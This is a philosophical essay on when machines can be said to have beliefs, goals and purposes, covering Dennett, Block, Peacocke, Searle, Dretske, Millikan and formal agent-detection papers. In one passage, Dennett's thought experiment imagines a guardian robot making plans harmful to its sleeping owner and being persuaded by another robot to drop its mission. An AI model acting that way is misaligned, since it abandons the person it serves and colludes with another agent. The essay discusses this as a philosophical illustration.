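Most of these results agree with common sense. The triangle that followed the walls simply turned whenever it met one, and once this is pointed out, people are less inclined to say that it wanted to avoid them. The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle wandering at random would probably not have reached it.

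Two of the results depend heavily on which descriptions the observer considers. The triangle that turned away from the magenta balloon counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to change their goals. When they required an agent to keep one goal throughout, the device description did far better. Neither kind of description fitted the random moves well, yet the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, because it considers only agents and devices. The probabilities are therefore only as good as the list of candidate descriptions, and nobody knows what that list should include for an unfamiliar machine.

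### Beliefs that fit every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start by asking which goals and beliefs someone could consistently attribute to a system, and leave open whether it is truly an agent. They think it is worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if the sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

In their framework, a theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She imagines an environment that the system "believes" it is in, and chooses some event in it to count as success. The environment needn't resemble the real one. She may attribute this belief and goal together to the system if nothing else it could do would make at least one success more likely in that environment.

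The researchers prove that this is possible for every system, although the attribution may be trivial. If a system is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history, there is even an imagined environment in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The system is interpreted as believing that if it ever departs from what it in fact does, it will permanently lose all chance of success. On this interpretation, the lectern stays where it is because it believes that a single step would end that chance.

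McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge to anyone who hopes to detect agents by their behaviour, citing Orseau and colleagues as an example. It defeats any test that can be passed just by finding some goal and beliefs that fit the behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to a test that also takes length into account, because the belief that one must do exactly this, and then exactly that, takes as long to state as the behaviour itself. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank attributions as better or worse. They doubt that such a contrived belief would ever help to explain a real agent, and suspect that the answer may lie in limits on memory and reasoning.

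Attributions need to be ranked because the framework allows an absurd one for the car and may exclude the sensible one. The sensible attribution is that the car wants to reach 100 km/h and knows that more throttle will make it go faster. But on a long climb, a purely proportional controller never gets the car to 100, although a stronger response would. Its behaviour therefore isn't optimal for that goal unless it also believes that there are no long climbs. The same behaviour is optimal if the controller believes, absurdly, that it must add exactly 3 points of throttle for each missing km/h or lose any chance of reaching 100.

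The researchers also ask whether the attributed beliefs change sensibly as the system receives information. They do, but they can differ from the beliefs an outside observer would hold. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once in two steps, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B would bring success. The rooms look the same from inside. An outside observer would bet nine to one that the system is in X. But if it is in X it has already succeeded, so its choice matters only in Y, and the best policy is always to choose B. It therefore acts as though it were certain that it was in Y.

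Anyone who inferred the system's beliefs from its choice would conclude that it had misjudged the evidence, even though it had reasoned perfectly. An observer can avoid this mistake by attributing a slightly different goal, one that the system can achieve only once. This attribution fits everything the system does, as the first one did. Under it, the system's beliefs change in the ordinary way, and the observer can say that the system thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there.

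### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two criticisms of comparing the lengths of descriptions. First, if a system makes only one choice, between left and right, no description of its behaviour is shorter than stating the choice, yet the system might still be an agent. Second, anyone who considers only what a system actually does can mistake luck for purpose. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

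Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is something that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would probably choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. The mouse can go left or right, but because of some ice it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

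(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, which swaps the two chances, and lets the mouse learn this from repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left, while one that merely has a habit of going right will keep going right.

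The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If she arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, it should stop adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that reaching a particular square was only a means to something else. But the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is even if getting it has no further effects, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it wants cheese for its own sake. They prove that their method identifies the decisions and goals correctly under strong assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best option available to it and that the experimenter can make whatever changes are needed in a way the agent can respond to.

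A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program is rewarded for successful actions. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally stops adapting once training ends. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

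We can apply the test to the car by supposing that a mechanic reverses the throttle linkage, so that a signal to open the throttle closes it. When the car slows to 92 km/h on the hill, the controller signals for 24 points more throttle. The throttle closes, the car slows further, and the controller responds to the larger gap by closing the throttle still more. By this test, the car is an agent only together with its engineers, because they would have reversed the sign of k if they had known about the linkage.

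The controller keeps the same rule on a hill, even though the slope changes what the throttle does. The same opening produces less speed there, so the controller opens the throttle wider, but it still adds 3 points for each missing km/h. Only its output has changed. This distinction between output and rule is clear for a controller whose rule fits on one line, but less clear for a more elaborate machine. Suppose a self-tuning controller measures the throttle's effect and reverses k if necessary. An engineer could say that it changes its rule for the throttle, or that it follows a fixed rule for setting k. The experimenter has to decide in advance which of the quantities she measures are individual events and which are standing rules, and a different decision may give a different answer.

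Despite this difficulty, the causal test has the important advantage that it can distinguish systems whose behaviour has so far been the same. Two route planners might give exactly the same directions today, although one looks up each route in a table and the other searches a map. If the city then closes a bridge and sends both planners the update, the one that searches finds a way round, while the other keeps directing drivers to the bridge. Someone who compared descriptions using only the directions given before the closure could not have told the planners apart. Like the porters in the lectern example, the closure checks the attribution in a situation that nobody had in mind when making it.

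### Why simplicity does not settle what someone wants

Even when it is worth attributing some goal to a system, one still has to work out which goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is harder than it looks. They imagine a computer that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and has to work out what she wants. It must divide her policy, π, into two parts. One is a reward function, R, which represents her desires. The other is a planner, p, which represents how she gets from desires to actions, including all her biases and mistakes. The only requirement is that together they produce her behaviour:

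p(R) = π

Any R can meet this requirement if p is strange enough. For example, a planner that ignores desires and always produces π is compatible with every R. So even complete knowledge of what someone would do doesn't rule out any desires.

The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest combination of planner and reward, much as Orseau and colleagues favour short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, because several absurd combinations are about as simple as any combination can be:

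- The person has no preferences at all, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants in any situation is to do what she in fact does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and always does the one thing that she wants not to do.

Anyone with a full description of her behaviour can construct each of these by adding a few short instructions. Every compatible combination must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that description.

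Reversed desires pose a further problem. If a sensible combination of p and R fits someone's behaviour, the same combination with a minus sign in front of both fits it too. The person then wants the opposite of what she seemed to want, and is as bad at getting it as she had seemed good at getting the original. Stich describes a man who buys chocolate although he knows it will give him hives. The sensible interpretation is that he likes chocolate, dislikes hives and sometimes gives in to temptation. On the reversed interpretation, he dislikes chocolate and longs for hives, but pursues these desires so badly that he usually stays healthy. Both interpretations predict the same purchases and are about equally simple.

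These alternatives matter a great deal to someone who wants to help the man, though not to someone who only wants to predict what he will buy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever the computer does on a person's behalf, some desires that can't be ruled out would make its choice fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

One reply is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a one-letter word for the sensible combination, that combination would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. This seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the sensible combination would already need to know which one it was.

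They also conjecture that the sensible combination is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with examples from psychology. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible combination has to specify the size of every such bias. Another reply is that these biases affect behaviour, so every complete description of the behaviour has to include their effects somehow. If people do act on something like desires and imperfect planning, the shortest description of what they do may well mention both, and the sensible combination may be as simple as any other.

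That is a good answer to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed combination, which would be nearly as simple. If each minus sign adds one bit, and weights halve for every bit, the odds favour the sensible combination by only 4 to 1. More observation will never improve those odds, because the two combinations always predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters need what they call normative assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Dennett makes them explicit by having the interpreter begin with the beliefs and desires that a thing ought to have. Kenton and colleagues also make one, that agents choose the best option.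 They need this assumption because a mouse that dreaded cheese but always did whatever was most likely to get it some would adapt to the ice exactly as an ordinary mouse does.

The car's behaviour also fits the reverse interpretation, that it detests travelling at 100 km/h and always chooses the throttle setting that brings it closest to that speed. Nobody takes this seriously, because everyone knows that engineers built the controller to hold the speed the driver sets. But people learned this from the engineers and the manual, and could not have learned it from the movements of the throttle. They would have less evidence for rejecting such an interpretation of a machine whose makers were unknown, or one that had not turned out as its makers intended.

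## Whether predictable behaviour is enough

Suppose an intentional description of a system is short and predicts what the system will do in situations nobody anticipated, and everyone agrees about which goals to attribute to it. On Dennett's strong claim, the system then has beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. In the early 1980s, the philosophers Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke each imagined something that behaves just as a person would, and argued that it has no mind because of how its behaviour is produced.

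### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One weakness of the test is that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considers a stricter standard that needs no judge, under which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligent" here means capable of thought or reason, not clever.

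He then describes a machine that meets the standard. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, which is a finite number, and keep those in which one party's remarks all make sense. To give that party a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would make. The machine stores the list and uses it as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
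2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. Someone who treated the machine as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and preferences, would predict its replies about as well as she could predict the real aunt's. But Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list.

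Block argues that the capacity to respond sensibly belongs to the machine, not to its programmers. If the judge were talking to the programmers by radio, they would hear each question and think of an answer, but nothing the judge types reaches them. Block objects to how the machine processes sentences, which is only by matching one string of them against another. The machine's history makes no difference to him, since he thinks it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

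Block argues against the premise that a capacity for intelligent behaviour in all circumstances is enough for thought. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as thought, not that every thinker must work as people do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had a very different psychology. He suspects that the missing "richness" has to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but says he wishes he could say more.

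His example suggests a more definite condition, that the processing must work on parts of the content. Suppose the judge mentions that Anna is older than Ben, and later that Ben is older than Carl. A person then asked which of the three is eldest combines the two remarks. The machine instead finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next sentence. If a programmer had entered "Carl" there by mistake, the machine would print "Carl", and none of its other answers would change.

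### A body controlled from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Peacocke imagines a human body, called The Body, that has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer The Body's history and a vast but finite number of conditional statements, which specify what a typical human would do given any past and any present stimulation. The Body therefore walks, chats and complains as a person would. Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". Cameron discusses this example together with Block's in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (2013).

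He is arguing against the premise that anything people can successfully interpret as a believer is one. The Body's neighbours would find it as easy to interpret as anyone else on the street. The story suggests that a believer must also contain whatever controls it, because a puppet's movements express the puppeteer's aims rather than its own. Dennett's concession about puppets controlled from Mars shows that he took this objection seriously.

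But distance alone can't be what matters. Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), argues that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside The Body should not change our opinion of The Body's mental life. Peacocke himself accepts that someone could think with a distant brain connected to the body by radio, as in a story by Dennett. He objects to the computer on Mars because it has no states that are related to one another as beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions are, so his objection is closer to Block's than the Martian setting suggests.

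Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable and gives another reason for leaving the Martians out. If an interpreter had to know whether thinking puppeteers controlled The Body, she would first have to find out whether the Martians think. But they might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and so on, so she could never finish.

The location of the controls matters more for deciding whose beliefs they are. In a later reply, which Cameron quotes, Dennett says that if the computer runs only this body, The Body is a person whose silicon brain is in an unusual place. If it coordinates several bodies, he says, the Martian program is the real agent and only makes the bodies appear to have separate beliefs. This suggests a better version of the condition, that whatever controls the behaviour must be part of the system we credit with the beliefs, wherever it is. This version tells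 us which system to credit if there is a believer at all, but Peacocke denies that there is one.

### How fast the table grows

Dennett also objected to an earlier version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He argued that intelligence has to cope with possibilities that multiply at every step, so a machine that only looked up its replies would soon need an impossibly large table.

Block gives some figures himself. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

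(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

The programmers need far less storage if they use a branching tree instead of storing each conversation separately. They choose one reply to each remark the judge might make, so only the judge's remarks add branches. If the judge has m options at each turn and makes n remarks, the tree needs m^n replies at the last step. The table below gives this number for Block's 10^15 options and for a hypothetical judge with only 1,000.

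| Remarks by the judge | Replies needed with 10^15 options | Replies needed with 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | 10^3 |
| 2 | 10^30 | 10^6 |
| 6 | 10^90 | 10^18 |
| 27 | 10^405 | 10^81 |
| 50 (about an hour) | 10^750 | 10^150 |

Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. With Block's figure, the tree needs more replies than that by the judge's sixth remark. Even if the judge has only 1,000 options, it needs more by the twenty-seventh. A system that works on parts of sentences grows far more slowly. Adding a new word might take one dictionary entry, whereas the tree needs new branches at every point where the judge could use the word.

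In *True Believers*, Dennett writes that his test for belief, although it mentions only behaviour, puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer. When engineers try to make a system handle ten per cent more inputs or words, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite, compact and fast, yet it can learn new vocabularies and theories almost without limit. Dennett infers that it must represent things in an economical way that it can keep extending, and says that human language is the only model we have of such a system. So if a machine of ordinary size can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, we can be confident that it isn't looking up whole conversations.

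Block thinks that clever programmers might postpone the problem for long enough. They could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words. They could also imitate an ordinary person, who misreads sentences, gets bored and rambles, and fill the gaps with tricks like Weizenbaum's. This might produce a machine that passes for a bored person in a short test. But the more it relied on such tricks, the less it would behave like someone who can respond sensibly to anything, and that capacity made the example a challenge to Dennett. Dennett's reply is convincing as a claim about machines that people could build.

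### What belief is and what we are likely to meet

Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be logically possible. If being intelligent just is having the capacity to respond sensibly, nothing could possibly have that capacity without being intelligent. A single imaginary exception would therefore refute the theory, even if the laws of physics rule it out. Block suggests that they may not, since the whole list might fit into a space the size of a head if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. Similarly, if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, a vet who hears a heartbeat can be sure that there are kidneys, but this doesn't mean that having kidneys consists in having a heart.

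This answer counts against Dennett because his strong claim is also about what believing is. The growth of the table shows that anything we meet with behaviour predictable enough to satisfy the claim will almost certainly have a rich internal organisation, but not that something predictable without such organisation would be a believer. Dennett treats the link between behaviour and inner representations as an empirical hypothesis, and warns against assuming that it must be true.

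Block reports that Dennett favoured an amended standard, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts the explosion of possibilities. Block objects that "averts" is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, an efficient lookup machine might count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not, because our brains may only postpone it too. A more important objection, which seems decisive, is that the amendment puts a condition on how the system produces its behaviour, so anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that behaviour is enough.

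Block also describes a computer that imitates a particular person by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation need not cause a combinatorial explosion. He says that this machine arguably does not think, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. The example is less convincing than the lookup machine, because an accurate simulation of the person's brain would have to reproduce, in some form, the relations among the states she thinks with.

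A defender of the strong claim can instead accept that Block's machine thinks, as Dennett eventually did, according to Cameron. Dennett asks us to imagine that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night preparing retorts to likely remarks. We would still call Wilde intelligent, and Dennett says the lookup machine likewise does its thinking "at a strange time". Cameron agrees that the machine thinks but rejects the comparison, because Wilde made up his own retorts. If a robot version of the machine admires a sunrise, its programmers did not have that thought in advance, since they were not there to see it.

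Cameron suggests that people dismiss the machine because they picture it consciously consulting a list, as a tourist consults a phrase book. The search would happen below the machine's awareness, like most of what happens in a brain. Cameron's suggestion may well explain some people's reaction, but it doesn't answer Block, who objects that the search is too simple to be thinking, whether or not the machine is aware of it.

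Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) tries to rule out the machine as a thinker without looking at its processing. According to Cameron, Ben-Yami compares the machine with Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who courts Roxane with poetic lines that Cyrano whispers to him. Anyone who knew where Christian got his lines could tell that he has no poetic ability. Similarly, the machine would have talked nonsense if its programmers had entered nonsense. Cameron replies that any thinker would talk nonsense if something went sufficiently wrong with whatever supports her thinking. This reply is fair and leaves interpretivists to choose between accepting the machine as a thinker and adding a condition about what goes on inside a thinker.

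*Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) describes the philosopher Robert Williams's theory, which includes such a condition from the start. To believe something, a subject must be in a distinct inner state that can recur and that plays the role of a belief. The interpretation that makes most sense of the subject then determines what the belief is about. The lookup machine probably fails this condition because it has no single state that recurs whenever it seems to believe that it is raining, only a different place in the tree for each conversation. McCarthy's theory also assigns beliefs to inner states but would be easier to satisfy, because an engineer could assign a set of beliefs to every place in the tree.

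Adding a condition like Williams's is the more attractive choice. It keeps the idea that interpretation determines what a belief is about, without implying that matching strings is thinking. But it means that a machine's behaviour, however impressive, is only evidence that it has beliefs.

### Three cars on one street

Cars that people could build raise the same questions. Suppose three cars are driving down a street towards a station. A person in a distant office drives the first by radio, using its cameras. The second has a fixed table that gives the steering and braking for each combination of sensor readings. The third has a map, a destination and a program that searches for a route. For a minute, all three behave identically. They stop at a red light, let a cyclist pass and turn left. A bystander who assumes that each car wants to get to the station predicts all three equally well.

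Their behaviour would differ if something unexpected happened:

| Event | Remotely driven car | Car with a table | Car that plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | Makes an emergency stop | Drives on | Drives on |
| A fallen tree blocks the street | Finds another way | Turns round, but may come back to the same tree | Finds another way |
| A passenger asks for the hospital instead | Goes to the hospital | Goes to the station | Goes to the hospital |

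The car with a table may come back to the tree because its table covers only the present readings. Suppose its sensors can distinguish ten situations each second. A table for the present moment needs ten entries, but one that covered the whole past minute would need 10^60. The manufacturer can build only the small table, so the car cannot take account of a tree it passed a minute ago.

This car is therefore not a counterexample to Dennett. Unlike Block's machine, which responds sensibly to everything, the car soon does something that makes no sense for an agent that wants to reach the station. Dennett requires predictions to be reliable and extensive, so he can deny that the car has this desire without examining how it works inside.

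The remotely driven car is different, because the bystander's predictions continue to succeed as long as the radio works. But it is the operator who wants to get to the station. This becomes clear when the link fails and the car can no longer deal with a tree or a change of plan. Dennett could treat the operator and the car as one system, much as he treated The Body and its computer. It is more natural, though, to say that the operator is using the car, because she has a life and desires of her own and someone else could take over her shift.

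The car that plans meets both conditions that the imaginary examples suggested, because it controls itself and works on parts of the content. When its camera detects the tree, the program marks one street on the map as blocked and takes this into account in every later route, whether the passenger wants the station or the hospital. Neither Block nor Peacocke gives a reason to deny that this car has beliefs, but they don't show that it has any either. Their examples identify two things a mind needs, and a system could have both and still lack something else it needs.

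An engineer can tell the cars apart before a tree falls by opening them up to see whether each contains a radio receiver, a table or a map. What she finds helps her predict what each car would do next. On List's view, it is also evidence about what the car believes, whereas on Dennett's strong claim it only helps with prediction.

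## Whose purposes a machine has

A car that plans its own route goes to the station because a passenger asked it to. Someone could agree that the car behaves as if it wanted to get there, and that assuming it does is the best way to predict what it will do, and still say that only the passenger wants anything. On this view, a car's aims are really those of the people who make and use it.

### Tools as extensions of people

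Searle relies on this proposal when he argues that people say doors know when to open because our tools extend our own purposes. This explanation works well for doors but less well for lightning. People say that lightning looks for the quickest way to the ground, though nobody made it to do anything. They must have other reasons for talking this way, and one is probably that it helps them predict things. Explaining why people say something also doesn't show that it is false. To show that the door has no purposes of its own, one needs an account of what it is to borrow a purpose.

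A purpose or meaning is derived if a thing has it only because designers or users gave it one. It is original if the thing has it without borrowing it from another mind. A blue line on a map means a river only because mapmakers and readers use it that way, and without them it would be a streak of ink. A car's fuel warning is slightly more complicated. When the fuel runs low, a float sinks and closes a circuit, and the lamp lights up whether or not anyone is looking. But the lamp is there to warn about fuel only because engineers wanted it to. If they had wired the same lamp to a door switch, it would warn of an open door. (This still gives the lamp more than Searle's thirsty lawn has, since the lamp really does mean something, even if the meaning is borrowed.)

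A person's thirst seems different, because nobody had to decide that it should be a desire to drink. A castaway whom no one will ever find still wants water.

### Screwdrivers, coins and hearts

Searle later argued that every function depends on observers. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, sets out and criticises this theory. A screwdriver has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people make it, use it or regard it as one. On Searle's account, a function, unlike a mere effect, belongs to a larger system that people define partly by values or purposes, and the object is supposed to perform it. A broken screwdriver can therefore still have the function of driving screws.

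Searle treats bodily organs the same way. In a passage that Triablogue (2006) quotes, he says we regard pumping blood as the heart's function because we take it for granted that life and survival are valuable. If we thought the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be better.

Weber (2017), in *How objective are biological functions*, replies that a statement about a function is incomplete until it mentions a goal. "The heart's function is to pump blood" is true or false only once someone adds a goal, such as "for the sake of survival". This is a useful clarification, but Searle can accept it. The heart's thumping equally serves the goal of making noise, so somebody still has to choose the goal, and Searle was talking about that choice.

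Kroes raises a different problem, that Searle never says what is enough to make something a screwdriver. Searle suggests in one place that the right physical features are enough, but a coin can turn a screw too, and Searle himself says that a coin isn't a screwdriver. The reason may be that the coin's designers meant it to be money, but Kroes asks why designers' intentions should count for more than users'.

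Kroes points out that if the right physical features were enough to make something a screwdriver, calling it one would add nothing to a description of its physics, and nobody's purposes would matter. He thinks purposes do matter, because screwdrivers wear out. A good screwdriver gradually becomes a bad one and finally stops being a screwdriver at all. We can only tell how far this has gone by judging how well it does what people want from it. Kroes concludes that artefacts have a dual nature, partly physical and partly a matter of what people intend.

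His question about designers and users raises a problem for the proposal about cars. Suppose a hire company fits its vans with a device that limits them to 110 km/h to save fuel, and a driver who is late wants to do 120. If the van's purposes are really people's, it matters which people, because the company and the driver disagree. One could say that the limiter has the company's purpose and the accelerator has the driver's, but then there is no single answer for the van as a whole.

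### How a fuel gauge can be wrong

Searle's theory of function also makes it hard to explain how thoughts get their meaning. If something has a function only because an observer values something, the observer must already have thoughts about things. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan therefore looked for functions that nobody assigned. They particularly wanted these functions to explain error, because beliefs can be false but few physical processes seem able to be wrong about anything.

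Dretske started with simple cases of one thing indicating another. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that he thinks even a cheap compass has a little original intentionality, because the Earth's magnetic field makes its needle point north whether or not anyone reads it. But a compass can't be mistaken in this sense. If someone puts a magnet beside it, the needle indicates the magnet's field instead. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit likewise doesn't indicate that anyone is at the door.

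For error, Dretske needs a difference between what a sign indicates and what it is supposed to indicate. A doorbell is supposed to indicate visitors, but only because people installed it for that. He thinks that animals and people can acquire such functions without anyone's help, through learning. Roughly, it happens like this:

1. Some state inside an animal tends to occur when a certain kind of thing is present.
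2. The animal learns to act on that state, because doing so works when the thing is there.
3. The state now has the function of indicating that kind of thing.
4. If something else later produces the state, the animal has made a mistake.

A walker who has learned to recognise horses may look at a cow at dusk and think she sees a horse. The cow caused her thought, but the thought's function is to indicate horses, so she is wrong.

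Millikan relies mainly on selection. On her theory, a thing's proper function is roughly whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them exist. *The Five Marks of the Mental* gives the standard example of the heart, which is for pumping blood and not for thumping because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. This distinguishes the heart's function from the noise it makes without appealing to what anyone values. The theory also allows for error. If a frog swallows a lead pellet thrown past it, the signal from its eye has misfired, because frogs have such signals for catching food.

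Suppose a car has a 60-litre tank and its float jams at the 15-litre mark. The driver has 2 litres left, but the gauge shows a quarter of a tank. The needle still correctly indicates the float's position, so the reading is false only if the gauge is supposed to show how much fuel there is. For Dretske, this function comes entirely from the engineers, so the gauge's error, like its meaning, derives from them. Millikan's theory also gives the gauge a proper function, because manufacturers kept making gauges of this kind when they found that they showed the fuel level. The gauge would keep this function even if its present owner thought it was an ornament, but the people who selected such gauges did so because they wanted to know how much fuel they had.

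Both theories have difficulty settling exactly what a signal means. A fuel gauge's needle could be read as meaning "a quarter of a tank, or a float that has jammed there", in which case it is never wrong. That reading is easy to dismiss because nobody installs a gauge to learn about floats. The frog's signal is harder to interpret, because acting on a signal for flies, for food or for small dark things that move would have fed its ancestors equally well.

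Dretske hoped that learning would settle such questions. Jerry Fodor objected that this theory allows for mistakes only after the learning period ends, and that this period has no clear end. Dretske also had to deny that any beliefs are innate. Dennett thinks learning has no advantage here, since selection also works by trial and error, over many generations instead of one lifetime.

### The vending machine in Panama

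In 1987 Dennett argued that this uncertainty about meaning affects people as well as frogs. His main example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. A good enough counterfeit also produces Q, and we then say the machine has made a mistake.

Panama has a coin called the quarter-balboa. For some years American mints struck it from the same blanks as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. Suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama and uses it there. Nothing inside it changes, and all three kinds of object still produce Q, but different ones now count as mistakes:

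| Object inserted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Good counterfeit | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett asks what Q means when the machine accepts its first Panamanian coin. He agrees with Millikan that this depends on why the machine is there. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, accepting that first coin is already correct. If the machine arrived by accident, Q means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

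Searle, Fodor and Dretske can accept all this, because they regard the meaning of Q as borrowed. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas that they sometimes find in their marshes. All the gas they have found so far is methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of that general type. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours one meaning over the other. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which they meant. His opponents think there must be one, even if neither the visitor nor the tribe can find out what it is.

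Dennett's answer is plausible for "glug", because it is hard to say what such a fact would be. It is less plausible as a general account of human thought. A thirsty tribesman may have no settled view about whether some unfamiliar liquid would count as water, but he certainly wants a drink. The example shows that the content of people's thoughts may be vague in borderline cases, which a defender of original purposes can accept.

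### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett also attacks the distinction more directly. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could build a fixed station in a good location, but somebody might build a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule about.

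The robot has to find energy, notice dangers and move away from them. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete or form alliances with their robots. You will be asleep, so it must make its own plans. Some of these may take a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and pursue another.

People who think that artefacts have only derived purposes must say that this robot has none of its own, since you built it to look after you. Dennett replies that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes human beings in much the same way, as "survival machines" for their genes. The argument can be set out like this:

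1. If something exists and is built as it is because it served the interests of something else, its purposes are derived.
2. Human beings exist and are built as they are because this served to preserve their genes.
3. So human purposes are derived.

Dennett thinks that human purposes are both real and derived, and that a robot's could be too. He accepts that genes have no intelligence or plans and that natural selection has no foresight. But he says selection is still sensitive to reasons, in that it favoured hearts because they pumped blood and not because of their rhythm.

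### Whether selection has any purposes to lend

Searle rejects the comparison because he thinks nobody can get a purpose from something that has none. In a passage from 1992, reprinted as *John Searle on Naturalizing Content*, he writes that there is "nothing normative or teleological about Darwinian evolution". In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) gives the example of a plant that turns its leaves towards the sun. Aristotle would have said that the plant does this to survive. After Darwin, we say that a growth hormone turns the leaves and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive, so survival is "just something that happens" and no longer the plant's goal.

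Dennett reads Darwin in the opposite way to Searle. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* credits Darwin with uniting the world of physics with the world of meaning and purpose. Dennett and Searle accept the same biology, so a discovery about plants is unlikely to settle their disagreement. If a "derived" purpose means one borrowed from another mind, Searle is right that human purposes aren't derived, because natural selection isn't a mind. Dennett's first premise is then false. If it just means a purpose explained by an earlier process of design, Dennett is right, but people who call a car's purposes derived usually mean something stronger.

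Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that the comparison fails even in Dennett's sense. If someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why it has the function of opening bottles. But selection acted on the hearts of your ancestors, not on yours. It can explain the function of your heart only if your heart is the same type of thing as theirs, and Nanay finds no good way to say what makes it so:

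- It can't be that both have the same function, because that is what we are trying to explain.
- It can't be shape, because fish hearts and human hearts look different, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- It can't just be common descent, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing isn't a foreleg.

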